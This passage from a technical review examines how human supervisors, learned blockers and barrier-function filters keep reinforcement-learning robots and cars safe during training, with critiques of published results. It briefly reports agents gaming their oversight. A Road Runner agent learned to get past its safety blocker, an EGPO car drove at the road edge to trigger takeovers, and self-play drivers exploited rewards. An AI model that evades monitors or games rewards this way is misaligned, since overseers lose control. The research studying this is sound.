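Applying this to people is difficult because the program learns the teacher's values by letting the teacher drive first and recording the rewards. This would take a long time with a person, and it requires a reward. RLIF requires less of its supervisor, who only has to recognise bad driving. With TS2C, the teacher doesn't have to do even that because the program decides when to intervene, but the program needs an estimate of how well the teacher would have done.

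## How much safer does supervision make training?

Safety during training and the safety of the finished policy need separate measurements. A robot can have almost no collisions in training because a person keeps rescuing it, and still crash once the person leaves. A car that crashed hundreds of times while learning may end up driving safely. IARL's 0% collision rate and PVP4Real's corridor trials both come from finished policies driving alone, while AGSA's safety cost counts violations during training.

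Road tests give a rough idea of how many collisions a human supervisor prevents. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports from companies that tested self-driving cars in California in 2014 and 2015. Google's cars drove 424,331 miles by themselves, and their test drivers took over 69 times for safety reasons. Google replayed these moments in a simulator and found that 13 would have ended in a collision. Nine accidents happened anyway, all of them the fault of other drivers. Without supervisors, Google might have had 22 collisions instead of nine. A robot learning by trial and error, which these cars were not, would need rescuing far more often.

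### Training a blocker

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), the aim was to train a program without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the human overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training. The programs played Atari video games, which can take 100 million steps to learn. Nobody can watch that many, so a classifier took over from the person:

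1. An untrained agent starts playing, with the game slowed down. The person checks each action before it reaches the game and replaces any catastrophic one with a safe one. The agent gets a penalty for every action the person blocks. This phase lasts about 4.5 hours.
2. The game stops while the program trains the blocker on the recorded images, actions and decisions. The researchers set its threshold low, so that it misses as few catastrophes as possible, even if it also blocks some harmless actions.
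3. The person leaves and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The blocker checks every action and never stops doing so.

The researchers chose which events counted as catastrophes: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then a blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. At the corridor robot's five steps a second, that would mean a crash every 33 minutes instead of every 40 seconds.

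All these figures describe training. Saunders and colleagues also counted how often the trained Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe, and found about one attempt in every 80 games. An agent that had received large penalties but no blocking never stopped causing catastrophes either. The reason was forgetting, since an agent that avoids a dangerous action gets no more reminders that the action is bad. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The robot therefore needs the blocker for as long as it keeps learning.

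The Pong blocker also worked on agents it hadn't been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing catastrophes. The first Road Runner blocker was less reliable. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat the easy first level and collect more points, so training rewarded deaths that the blocker missed. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to get past the blocker and die by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The death rate then rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

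### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

time = time per decision × steps per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

A blocker takes longer to train when the robot is better at avoiding catastrophes, because there are fewer attempts to learn from. In Pong, a decision took 0.8 seconds on average, the agent attempted one catastrophe every 166 steps, and the blocker needed 120 examples, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 steps. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days without a break, or nearly a year of eight-hour shifts.

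Some catastrophes also occur only late in a task. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and watching it would take a person at least a year. A person supervising a delivery robot would have the same problem if the robot spent months in corridors before reaching its first loading dock.

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to train a better blocker with less human time. Their agent had to cross a small grid-world island without stepping into the water. It first learned a model that predicted the next image and reward for each move. A planner then used this model to choose moves, much as LaND's planner does. A person blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps before the blocker took over. The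 researchers later used the successful runs to start training an ordinary policy.

They compared this blocker with one trained on data from an agent that had no model:

| Steps watched by a person | Accuracy, with model | Accuracy, without | Dangerous moves caught, with model | Dangerous moves caught, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 57% | 100% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 55% | 92% | 100% |
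| 1,000 | 89% | 78% | 100% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

The blocker's average accuracy is 88% with the model and 69% without it, which the paper reports as 20% higher. The last two columns, which show the share of dangerous moves caught, matter more for safety. They average 98% with the model and 98.5% without it, which doesn't support the paper's claim that the model-based blocker caught more. The improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, which let the agent explore more freely.

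The blocker reduced the number of catastrophes during training. The agent without a model stepped into the water 188 times with no blocker and 157 times with one. The model-based agent did so 100 times with no blocker and 22 times with one, so planning with a model prevented many catastrophes even without a blocker. The count of 157 is surprisingly high, because the blocker caught 96% of dangerous moves in a separate test. The agent without a model probably reached states unlike those in the test.

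### When the last moment is too late

A blocker that judges only the next action can save a robot that can stop at once, but a loaded delivery robot rolling down a ramp may need the intervention two metres earlier. Saunders and colleagues deliberately used only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment.

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested both situations with a simulated puck that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The puck could stop within one step in the easy version but needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed in the hard one. The paper's method, MBHI, uses a learned model to predict where the current policy would take the puck over the next several steps. If the blocker rates any predicted state as too dangerous, a planner immediately chooses a different action.

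A version of the Saunders method, with the same blocker and planner but no look-ahead, worked on the easy puck task. It failed on the hard puck task, and on a simulated arm and a simulated four-legged robot that had to avoid barriers. MBHI had almost no catastrophes during training in either puck task, and fewer than the Saunders version in the other two tasks. The look-ahead has to be long enough for the robot to stop, so setting its length requires knowing the task in advance. Making it longer than that helped little.

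The person supervised for about three hours for the puck and the arm and five for the four-legged robot. To collect examples of danger quickly, Xu and colleagues removed the penalty for catastrophes during this phase and sometimes started the agent next to an obstacle. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot it would cause extra near-collisions, and probably some collisions, before the blocker existed.

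### EGPO and its bound

EGPO (Expert Guided Policy Optimization), the method that TS2C improved on, keeps an expert present throughout training. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) mostly used a simulated expert that had already learned to drive. For each command the learning car proposes, the expert calculates the probability that it would give the same command. If this probability is below a threshold η, the expert drives. EGPO also limits how often the car may need the expert. Without this limit, the car learned to trigger takeovers by driving straight at the edge of the road, and it failed every test.

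The paper gives an upper limit on the danger during training:

V ≤ ε / (1 − γ) × [1 + 1/η + K · γ / (1 − γ)]

V is the expected number of unsafe steps in a training drive, with later ones discounted by γ. ε is an upper limit on the probability that the expert's own action is unsafe at any step. K is the size of the largest set of commands the expert would accept in any state. When the expert drives alone, the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most ε / (1 − γ). The factor in square brackets is how many times larger this limit becomes when a learner shares the driving. A stricter expert has a higher η and accepts fewer commands, so the limit falls.

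The formula assumes that ε is small in *every* state, including difficult ones that only a learner would get into. A person who drives well may be much less reliable at recovering a car that is already skidding. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) adds that EGPO needs an expert who is good at the particular task, so a new task requires a new expert.

The limit is very loose with realistic numbers. The simulated expert had 1.26 violations per test drive, and a drive lasted at most 1,500 steps, so ε must be at least 0.00084. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the limit is 0.084 × (1 + 20 + 99), or about ten discounted violations per drive, while the measured number was close to zero.

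The proof also has a gap because it assumes that the learner's probability density never exceeds 1. Probabilities for separate actions such as "left" and "right" stay within that limit, but densities for continuous steering commands can exceed it. A confident policy could concentrate on a narrow range of dangerous commands that the expert accepts, and the theorem's limit would then no longer hold. The measurements are therefore better evidence for EGPO than the theorem is.

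In the main experiment, EGPO's car had almost no violations during training, fewer than the expert had when driving alone. After training, it averaged 0.56 violations per test drive and reached its destination in 85% of tests, compared with 1.26 and 86% for the expert. A car trained by behaviour cloning averaged only 0.13 violations, partly because it drove more slowly (an average of 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO's car), but it reached its destination in only 57% of tests. Violations in training rose when EGPO was supervised by experts with success rates of only 60% and 30%.

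A smaller experiment used a real person, who supervised a car on a single simulated map. The two methods for comparison were standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, each with a limit on violations but no supervisor:

| Method | Training steps | Safety cost in training | Cost per 1,000 steps | Cost per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO with a person | 15,000 | 6.1 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 90% |
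| PPO with a limit | 200,000 | 285 | 1.4 | 0.43 | 60% |
| SAC with a limit | 185,000 | 453 | 2.4 | 0.06 | 94% |

Training with a person supervising had 46 and 74 times fewer safety violations in total. Most of that difference came from the shorter training, since violations per step were only about 3.5 and 6 times lower. Both effects are useful, because a robot that learns in fewer steps has fewer chances to crash. After training, however, SAC's car had the fewest violations, despite having by far the most while learning. The difference after training is small compared with the variation between drives, but there is no sign that a safer training run produced a safer car.

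### How far the robot travels before anyone reacts

The distance a robot covers before a correction is its speed multiplied by the person's delay. At 1 m/s, a delay of 0.8 seconds means 0.8 metres. If the corridor robot suddenly turns towards the wall from the middle of its 2.5-metre corridor, its centre starts 1.25 metres from the wall and moves 0.8 metres closer before the person corrects it. That leaves 0.45 metres for the braking distance and the front half of the robot. Halving the speed would halve the reaction distance and cut the braking distance by more than half.

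The 0.8 seconds is realistic for trained people who expect a problem. In the California data, Dixit and colleagues found that test drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take control after the car raised an alarm. At 50 km/h, a car covers 11.5 metres in that time. The times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.9 seconds at one of the two companies that reported them precisely. They also exclude the time it takes to notice a danger, which a learning robot's supervisor usually has to do without an alarm before reacting.

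Drivers also reacted slightly more slowly as the cars covered more miles. The correlations were weak, at 0.12 and 0.16. Dixit and colleagues think growing trust in the cars may explain the slower reactions.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, people supervising simulated cars sometimes didn't react in time or took over too late to prevent a crash. Late corrections also harmed the finished policy. A separate test with a simulated humanoid and a simulated expert compared equally large sets of corrections. A measure of how often runs ended early rose from 2.1 with short delays to 4.3 with average delays and 6.7 with long ones.

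Their remedy is to ask the person afterwards how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent the crash). The program uses the answers to learn which earlier actions were probably dangerous. In tests on a simulated motorway after training, the car crashed or left the road 34% of the time when the answers were precise and 58% when they were rough, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. This makes the finished policy safer, but it can't undo the crashes that happened during training.

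### Attention over a long session

People become worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews research on drivers who supervise partly automated cars. In the studies of sustained attention it draws on, performance declines mostly in the first 15 minutes, then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. The decline is worse when the task demands little and the events are rare. One study cited in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* found that people detected 15% fewer targets after 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

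Some psychologists argue that the artificial design of laboratory tasks causes the decline in vigilance. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* takes this objection seriously but notes that drivers of automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events in realistic conditions.

As a robot learns, a fall in its supervisor's detection rate partly cancels the benefit of its progress. Suppose the robot gets into danger 100 times an hour at first and the supervisor catches 98% of these cases, so that two end in a crash. Later the robot gets into danger only ten times an hour, but the supervisor's detection rate has fallen by 15%, to about 83%. That still leaves about 1.7 crashes an hour, so training is hardly any safer.

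The corridor robot's supervision lasted only seven minutes, too short for most of this decline in attention to occur. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch for 4.5 hours, but the agent was attempting a catastrophic action every couple of minutes at that stage, which probably helped the person stay alert. Short shifts are an obvious precaution for longer training.

### What 20 trials without a failure can prove

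PVP4Real's robot passed all 20 of its emergency-stop trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be (1 − p)^20. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

Passing all 20 trials rules out only failure rates above about 14% at 95% confidence, because a robot that fails 14% of the time would still pass every trial in one series out of 20. IARL's drone had no collisions in ten layouts. If each layout counts as one trial, that would rule out only collision rates above 26%.

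| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes independent trials. Twenty runs in the same corridor on the same afternoon, with the same person stepping out, provide less evidence than twenty runs in different buildings. They also test only one trained policy, and training again might produce a worse one.

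Estimating the rate of rare accidents takes far more data. Nobody died in Google's 424,331 miles of supervised driving. By the same calculation, that record is compatible with one death every 142,000 miles, about 760 times California's average rate for ordinary traffic.

### Letting a formula step in

An automatic filter can correct a robot's commands without a person's delays or lapses in attention. It usually uses a *control barrier function*, a formula whose value is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the safety boundary and negative beyond it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the filter as making the smallest change to the robot's command that satisfies the safety rule.

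Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used such a filter to train a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among round obstacles. Here h is the distance from the robot's edge to the nearest obstacle or wall. The rule is

∇h · v ≥ −α · h

v is the robot's velocity, and ∇h is a direction pointing straight away from the obstacle. The left side is therefore the speed at which the gap grows, and it is negative when the robot approaches. With α = 1 per second, a robot half a metre from a box may approach it at no more than 0.5 m/s, and at ten centimetres no more than 0.1 m/s. If the policy asks for 1 m/s straight at the box from half a metre away, the filter cuts the speed to 0.5. It leaves any sideways movement alone, so the robot can still go round the box.

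The robot also gets a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction. Yang and colleagues trained policies with the filter, the penalty, both or neither, and tested the finished policies in 1,000 random layouts:

| Used in training | Success with the filter left on | Success with the filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
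| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Both policies trained with the filter avoided violations during training, but the one trained without the penalty came to depend on the filter. On its own, it did worse than a policy trained with no protection. IARL's drone had the same problem when it trained without imitating its supervisor. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the finished policy's safety, since 92.7% and 91.9% are too close to tell apart. The filter mainly made training safer, though it also seemed to help when the researchers added noise to the robot's movements. Success was then 91.7% with both the filter and the penalty, and 87.6% with the penalty alone.

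They also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation and then ran it on real hardware without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when its commands would have taken it into them. The paper doesn't report how many trials they ran or how many failed.

The filter needs a formula for danger, the position and size of every obstacle, and a model of how commands move the robot. All of this is available in simulation. The real humanoid used a depth camera to find obstacles and treated each one as a cylinder. Yang and colleagues leave barriers based directly on camera data to future work. They did not run the filter on the real robot, partly because its position estimates were noisy. The simple rule above also assumes that obstacles stand still and that the robot can change its speed at once. If a pedestrian walks towards the robot, the gap shrinks even when the robot has stopped.

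A corridor supervisor can spot hazards without these formulas, such as a door about to open, a wet floor, a dog lead stretched across the path or an elderly visitor frightened by the robot. To write barriers for such hazards, an engineer has to think of each one in advance, as with hand-written rewards. EGPO's experiments suggest that simple rules can miss a lot. When the expert took over according to a rule based on the distance to other vehicles and the edge of the road, the trained car succeeded in 57% of tests instead of 85%.

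A real robot should probably have both a filter to handle walls and boxes and a person to handle everything else, although a supervisor with fewer dangers to watch for is more likely to miss one.

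## How much faster does a guided robot learn?

Researchers measure learning speed in environment steps, steps in which a person controls the robot, minutes of human attention, or elapsed time, and the fastest method by one measure can be among the slowest by another.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *FlashNav*, trained several robots to navigate entirely in simulation, with nobody supervising. One of them was a Unitree Go2, the four-legged model that also learned to follow people with PVP4Real. Its training looks very different from the corridor robot's:

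| | Corridor robot | Simulated Go2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,000 | 259,000 |
| Human supervision | 7 minutes | None |
| Time to train | Up to 15 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Time for the same steps on a real robot, at five a second | 7 minutes | 14 hours |

The Go2 needed about 130 times as many steps to learn as the corridor robot, but it learned up to 30 times faster by the clock because the computer ran about 8,700 steps a second. The tasks also differed. The Go2's policy received distances to obstacles and the direction of its goal, while the corridor robot had to interpret raw images. Neither training time includes writing the software.

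The number of steps a robot takes to learn matters a great deal on real hardware, where each step takes real time, but hardly matters in a fast simulator.

In the PVP experiments, Peng and colleagues also counted the steps in which a person was driving. This count leaves out the time the person spends watching, which can be most of the session. It is also zero, the best possible score, for any robot that trains alone, including one that learns nothing.

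### H-DSAC: learning a spread as well as a value

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports most of these measures for one method, H-DSAC (Human-Guided Distributional Soft Actor-Critic). H-DSAC builds on PVP and keeps PVP's labels of +1 for the person's command and −1 for the command it overrides.

PVP's network gives each action a single value. H-DSAC's network gives it a mean Q and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve of possible values. For the person's command, training minimises

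(1 − Q)² / (2σ²) + log σ

The target is −1 instead of 1 for the overridden command. The first term pulls the mean towards the target, and the second stops the network from reducing the error penalty by making σ very large.

Suppose people override a certain left turn half the time and make the same turn themselves the other half. PVP learns a value of 0. H-DSAC also learns a mean of 0, but with a standard deviation of 1, which reflects the conflicting labels. Because the formula divides by σ², an error of a given size moves the mean 16 times as much at σ = 0.5 as at σ = 2. A single odd takeover therefore distorts the mean less where the labels already conflict.

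The policy is trained to maximize only the mean value of its actions and a bonus for varying them. The spread therefore affects how the car learns values, but uncertainty alone doesn't make it avoid an action. Unlike PVP4Real, H-DSAC has no separate loss for copying the person.

Li and colleagues tested H-DSAC in the MetaDrive simulator, where people supervised with a steering wheel. The cars trained on 20 roads and then drove alone on ten others:

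| Method | Steps driven by a person | Total steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 1,000,000 | 45,120 | 3.92 | 44% |
| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 1.00 | 73% |
| DSAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |
| Behaviour cloning | 50,000 | 50,000 | – | 0.12 | 0% |
| CQL | 50,000 | 50,000 | – | 1.45 | 9% |
| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 50,000 | 56 | 2.10 | 30% |
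| IWR | 37,100 | 50,000 | 49 | 4.00 | 70% |
| PVP | 15,700 | 50,000 | 34 | 0.65 | 80% |
| H-DSAC | 14,800 | 50,000 | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |

PPO, SAC and DSAC learned from the simulator's reward with no human help. DSAC is H-DSAC's algorithm without the human guidance. Cloning and CQL (Conservative Q-Learning) learned from recordings of a person driving, without doing any driving during training.

H-DSAC trained for a twentieth as many steps as DSAC and had about 1/230 as many crashes in training. Per step, it crashed about a twelfth as often. A person driving for 50,000 steps had 23 crashes, so sharing control with a robot that was still learning added only nine. The difference in final success rate, 83% against 77%, is within the variation between training runs.

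The distributional value seems to have made little difference to learning speed. H-DSAC needed only 6% fewer human-driven steps than PVP. Its success rate was three points higher, with three training runs each and a standard deviation of three to five points. Safety after training improved more clearly, with about half as many crashes per drive.

### Two hours on a campus road

Li and colleagues then trained a real vehicle on a route around Tianjin University. The policy received the vehicle's speed and position in the lane, 240 distances to surrounding obstacles and the next 30 points on the route. A driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

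For the first 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes at ten steps a second, the vehicle behaved almost at random and the driver took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, though its speed still fluctuated. At about 50,000 steps, pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles made the training harder. Takeovers rose sharply, then fell again by 60,000 steps. By 80,000 steps, or 2 hours 13 minutes, the vehicle completed the route without help.

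The jump at 50,000 steps shows that the takeover rate depends on the difficulty of the road as well as the skill of the robot. Without the added traffic, readers might have concluded from the falling curve that the vehicle had nearly finished learning.

After training, the vehicle also drove a second campus route, where it avoided an obstacle and crossed a busy junction. Li and colleagues don't give the number of test drives, and they trained no other method on the real vehicle. A million steps without human help would have taken 28 hours of driving, with 7,440 crashes if the vehicle had crashed as often as DSAC did in simulation.

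### Help for robots that have stopped improving

A person can also step in after a robot has learned what it can by itself. *Hu-bot* (Miras, Mocanu and Eiben, 2023) tested this with the Robobo, a small two-wheeled robot that carries a smartphone as its camera. In a simulated arena two metres square, the robot had to find and approach seven green boxes within 200 steps of 0.4 seconds each.

*Efficacy* is the average number of boxes the robot reached, from 0 to 7, and *efficiency* is the number of steps it used, where fewer is better. Both describe how the trained robot performed, not how quickly it learned.

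The robot first learned alone for 35,000 steps, in 21 training runs. Ten runs produced a robot with no visible faults. In the other 11, the robot got stuck at walls, turned needlessly or, in the worst cases, only spun or drove straight ahead. Miras and colleagues continued each of these 11 runs twice, once with a person taking over by joystick and once without. Both continuations had the same settings and the same number of extra steps, at most 5,000.

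With help, the robots reached 6.5 boxes on average, compared with 5 without, a reported 30% gain in efficacy. They used 153 steps instead of 174, a 12% gain in efficiency. The two gains overlap, because a robot that misses a box always uses all 200 steps. Help improved 7 of the 11 runs.

These averages leave out the ten runs that needed no help. If those runs are counted at seven boxes each, the average over all 21 runs would rise from about 6.0 to 6.7, an increase of 13%.

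The only helper, Miras, had worked on the system and could practise without limit. Miras helped for 31,000 steps in total, or about three and a half hours at the robot's normal speed. In simulation, throwing away a bad run and starting again takes less effort than guiding the robot. Ten of the 21 runs turned out well, so two or three attempts would usually be enough. On a real robot, however, each attempt would take almost four hours.

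Miras and colleagues also tested two trained policies on physical robots, the best one trained with human help and the best one trained without it. In 21 trials each, the physical robots reached 3% fewer boxes than the simulated ones with the helped policy and 1% fewer with the unhelped policy. Both policies therefore transferred well from simulation, but the trials don't show that human help matters more in reality, since both policies were already among the best.

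### Are the comparisons fair?

Many experiments replace the person with a simulated expert, which someone has to train first. In the simulated tests of PVP4Real, the unaided methods had learned almost nothing when Peng and colleagues stopped them after 40,000 steps. The expert that guided PVP4Real had trained for 20 million steps, 500 times as many, with one of those same methods. Cai and colleagues also trained the experts in their PPL tests for 20 million steps. If the expert's training steps counted towards the guided robot's total, the robot would be the slower learner.

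Leaving out the simulated expert's training can reasonably be defended, because the expert stands in for a person who can already drive, and nobody counts the years that person took to learn. When the methods being compared use the same expert, as PPL and PVP do, the omission doesn't favour either one. It does matter when a guided robot is compared with one that learns alone, because the guided robot has access to a finished solution from the start.

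A simulated expert can also favour methods that wouldn't do as well with real people. RLIF did very well in its own simulated tests, where the expert stepped in according to RLIF's model of people. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four real people supervise simulated robot arms, RLIF failed to learn within the allowed number of steps. (In its own test with a real arm and a real person, it had succeeded, so the task matters too.)

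The second problem is deciding when to stop training the unaided robot. In their EGPO experiment with a real person, Peng and colleagues trained an unaided car until it succeeded about as often as the guided one, which took about 12 times as many steps. Li and colleagues instead gave every unaided method a million steps. If DSAC had already reached 77% after 500,000, H-DSAC's advantage would be tenfold, not twentyfold. In GUIDE, which also compared against the same algorithm without human ratings, the ratings only halved the training time.

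The baselines often lack information that the guided robot has. In the EGPO experiment, the car trained by behavioural cloning had 15,000 steps of human data but never practised, and it succeeded in 0% of tests. The unaided cars in the H-DSAC experiment had a reward and practice but no demonstrations. Baselines can also have an advantage, as in the PVP experiment, where the unaided ones could use the simulator's reward and PVP had none.

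A better test would give both robots the same reward and demonstrations, let both practise, and add a supervisor to only one. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with a simulated robot arm that had to fit a nut over a peg. All its training started from 100 demonstrations. A method called HIL-SERL added the supervisor's takeovers to ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for success.

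Ankile and colleagues let the arm learn alone for 150,000 steps, until it succeeded in 36% of tests, then continued the run with and without an operator. The arm first reached 80% after another 60,000 steps with the operator and another 100,000 without. The operator's help reduced the additional steps needed to reach 80% by 40%, but took up to 3.1 hours of the operator's time. By 300,000 steps, the success rates were 94% with the operator and 90% without, too close to establish a difference.

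When the operator helped from the first step, the arm learned more slowly. After 12 hours of help in three separate sessions, none of the arms had exceeded 8%, while the arm without help was at 26%. A fault in the operator's controls affected part of these sessions, but the one that ran entirely on corrected software ended at 0%. The arm may have learned more slowly because the operator took over so often that it rarely practised the difficult part. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact figures could change if the experiment were repeated.

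Early help may not slow learning for every method. The corridor robot had help from the start and learned in minutes. It used PVP4Real, which copies the person's commands and immediately gives them a high value, whereas HIL-SERL can't tell that a command was good until a reward arrives. Early takeovers may therefore suit methods that learn directly from corrections better than methods that depend on a rare reward.

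Ankile and colleagues also made each supervised session more useful by choosing where the robot started. In one of their tasks, 95% of failures came from a quarter of the starting positions, so a supervisor who starts the robot just anywhere mostly watches it succeed. On three tasks with real robot arms, restarting from earlier failures and learning a value function raised success by 10 to 34 percentage points over HG-DAgger with the same number of supervised episodes. Someone supervising a robot in a corridor could similarly put it back in front of the doorway where it last went wrong.

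### Training at scale without a supervisor

FlashNav is fast because its simulation is simple. It keeps a flat map on a graphics card and moves up to 1,024 simulated robots through it at once. For each robot, it calculates the distances to obstacles and checks for collisions, but it renders no camera images and simulates hardly any physics. A robot gains 10 points for reaching the goal and 2 points for every metre of progress, and loses 10 points for a collision.

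Adding robots eventually does little to speed up training. Going from 64 to 1,024 robots made the simulator four to eight times faster but training only 1.7 times faster, presumably because updating the networks had become the bottleneck.

On BARN, a benchmark of cluttered simulated courses, FlashNav followed a route from a conventional planner and reached the goal in 94% of 300 trials, colliding in the rest. The next best method in the comparison, which also had a planned route, succeeded in 88%. When FlashNav instead headed straight for the goal, it succeeded in 80% of trials and collided in 11%.

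Wang and colleagues then ran FlashNav policies on four real robots without further training. The policies had trained for 259,000 to 433,000 steps, which took 30 to 50 seconds. Each robot reached its goal in all five trials among stationary obstacles, but with so few trials, any one robot's failure rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. The robots also got past pedestrians who stepped into their path, but Wang and colleagues give no success rate for this and leave training with moving obstacles to future work.

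In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning*, Salimpour, Peña-Queralta and colleagues (2025) had more trouble with moving obstacles. They trained 64 simulated robots in parallel and moved the policy to a real TurtleBot 4. On four courses with stationary obstacles, it succeeded in 10, 10, 8 and 7 out of ten trials. A policy that trained with moving obstacles from the start learned poorly even in simulation. Learning to avoid stationary obstacles first helped, but the policy still struggled when obstacles moved in ways it hadn't met in training. The corridor robot, which learned among real people, passed a moving person in 90% of its trials.

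Training in simulation can also work outdoors. In *UrbanVerse* (2025), a simulation-trained policy drove a delivery robot 337 metres through city streets without a collision, though a person had to intervene twice. *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (2025) reports that a policy trained entirely in simulation succeeded 31 percentage points more often on a real robot than its counterpart trained on real-world data. If a good simulator exists, there is little reason to spend human hours on basic obstacle avoidance. Many robots and places don't have one, however, and *NavRL++* (2026) still calls the transfer from simulation to reality an unresolved challenge.

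In *self-play*, many copies of the same driving policy learn from each other on a simulated road, without human data. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies meant for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They handled junctions without collisions in constructed tests, but they also ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other cars giving way. Human drivers may give way less reliably than copies of the same policy, so learning to drive among people needs more than good simulated physics.

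Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, added 30 minutes of human driving to this kind of training. The learning driver gets a simple reward for reaching its goal safely, and a second term keeps it close to the way people drive, so it learns the conventions of the road from people while doing nearly all its practice in simulation. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the resulting policies coordinated with recorded human drivers they hadn't seen. Comparable imitation methods use 2,500 times as much human data, which would be 1,250 hours.

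### One demonstration instead of live corrections

Where a robot does have to learn on real hardware, a program can take over some of the supervisor's work. AutoSERL, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tested on robot arms, replaces live corrections with a single recorded demonstration:

1. As the arm practises, the program compares its position with a stretch of the recorded path that moves forward over time. If the arm is more than two centimetres away, the program steers it back, unless that would mean going backwards along the path.
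2. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
3. Once the arm completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening, so that the arm can find a better way of its own.

Liu and colleagues compared this with HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and a person correcting the arm live. They also tested SERL, the same kind of learning with 20 demonstrations but no corrections. SERL trained for as long as AutoSERL had needed to succeed in 50 out of 50 trials:

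| Task | Minutes to 50/50, AutoSERL | Minutes to 50/50, HIL-SERL | SERL's success in AutoSERL's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 | 40% |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0% |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 12% |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0% |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0% |

AutoSERL needed 154 minutes for all six tasks, compared with 237 for HIL-SERL. Its arm also improved on the demonstration in the power-plug task, learning to finish in 54 steps after a clumsy demonstration that took 99. But a person still had to label whether each attempt succeeded to provide the reward, so AutoSERL reduces the need for human attention less than its name suggests.

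The objects also started in the same place every time in these comparisons, so a recorded path was a good guide. The main problem with using the idea for navigation is that it relies on objects staying in place. In the corridor, boxes changed position and people walked through, so steering the robot back to a recorded path could drive it into a box that had since been moved there. A program could first check the path against the robot's sensors, but it would then need a working obstacle detector and a way to plan around obstacles.

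## Does the robot behave well once the person hands back control?

A person hands back control after every takeover, and permanently when training ends. The robot may then reach a state it never learned to handle because a person always rescued it from there. If its policy has a memory, that memory may also have formed while a person was steering.

### States the robot never had to handle

Wang and colleagues call the states where a person takes over the "intervened zone". Masking kept IARL's drone from training in these states, and without imitation it collided in 42% of tests once the supervisor was gone.

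A newer experiment, in which a program rather than a person corrects the robots, separates two causes of this kind of failure. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross a ten-metre-wide arena with four round obstacles. During training, a filter like the one in CBF-RL corrected every dangerous command. When the researchers removed the filter, robots trained with SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm, collided in 98.3% of runs.

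Much of this came from the credit problem that takeovers also cause. SAC gave high values to dangerous commands because the filter had made them harmless. Gadipudi and colleagues switched to an algorithm that learns only from the commands the robots carried out, and collisions fell to 8%. But the filter had also kept near-collisions out of the data. With 16 robots in the arena instead of three, every run had a collision.

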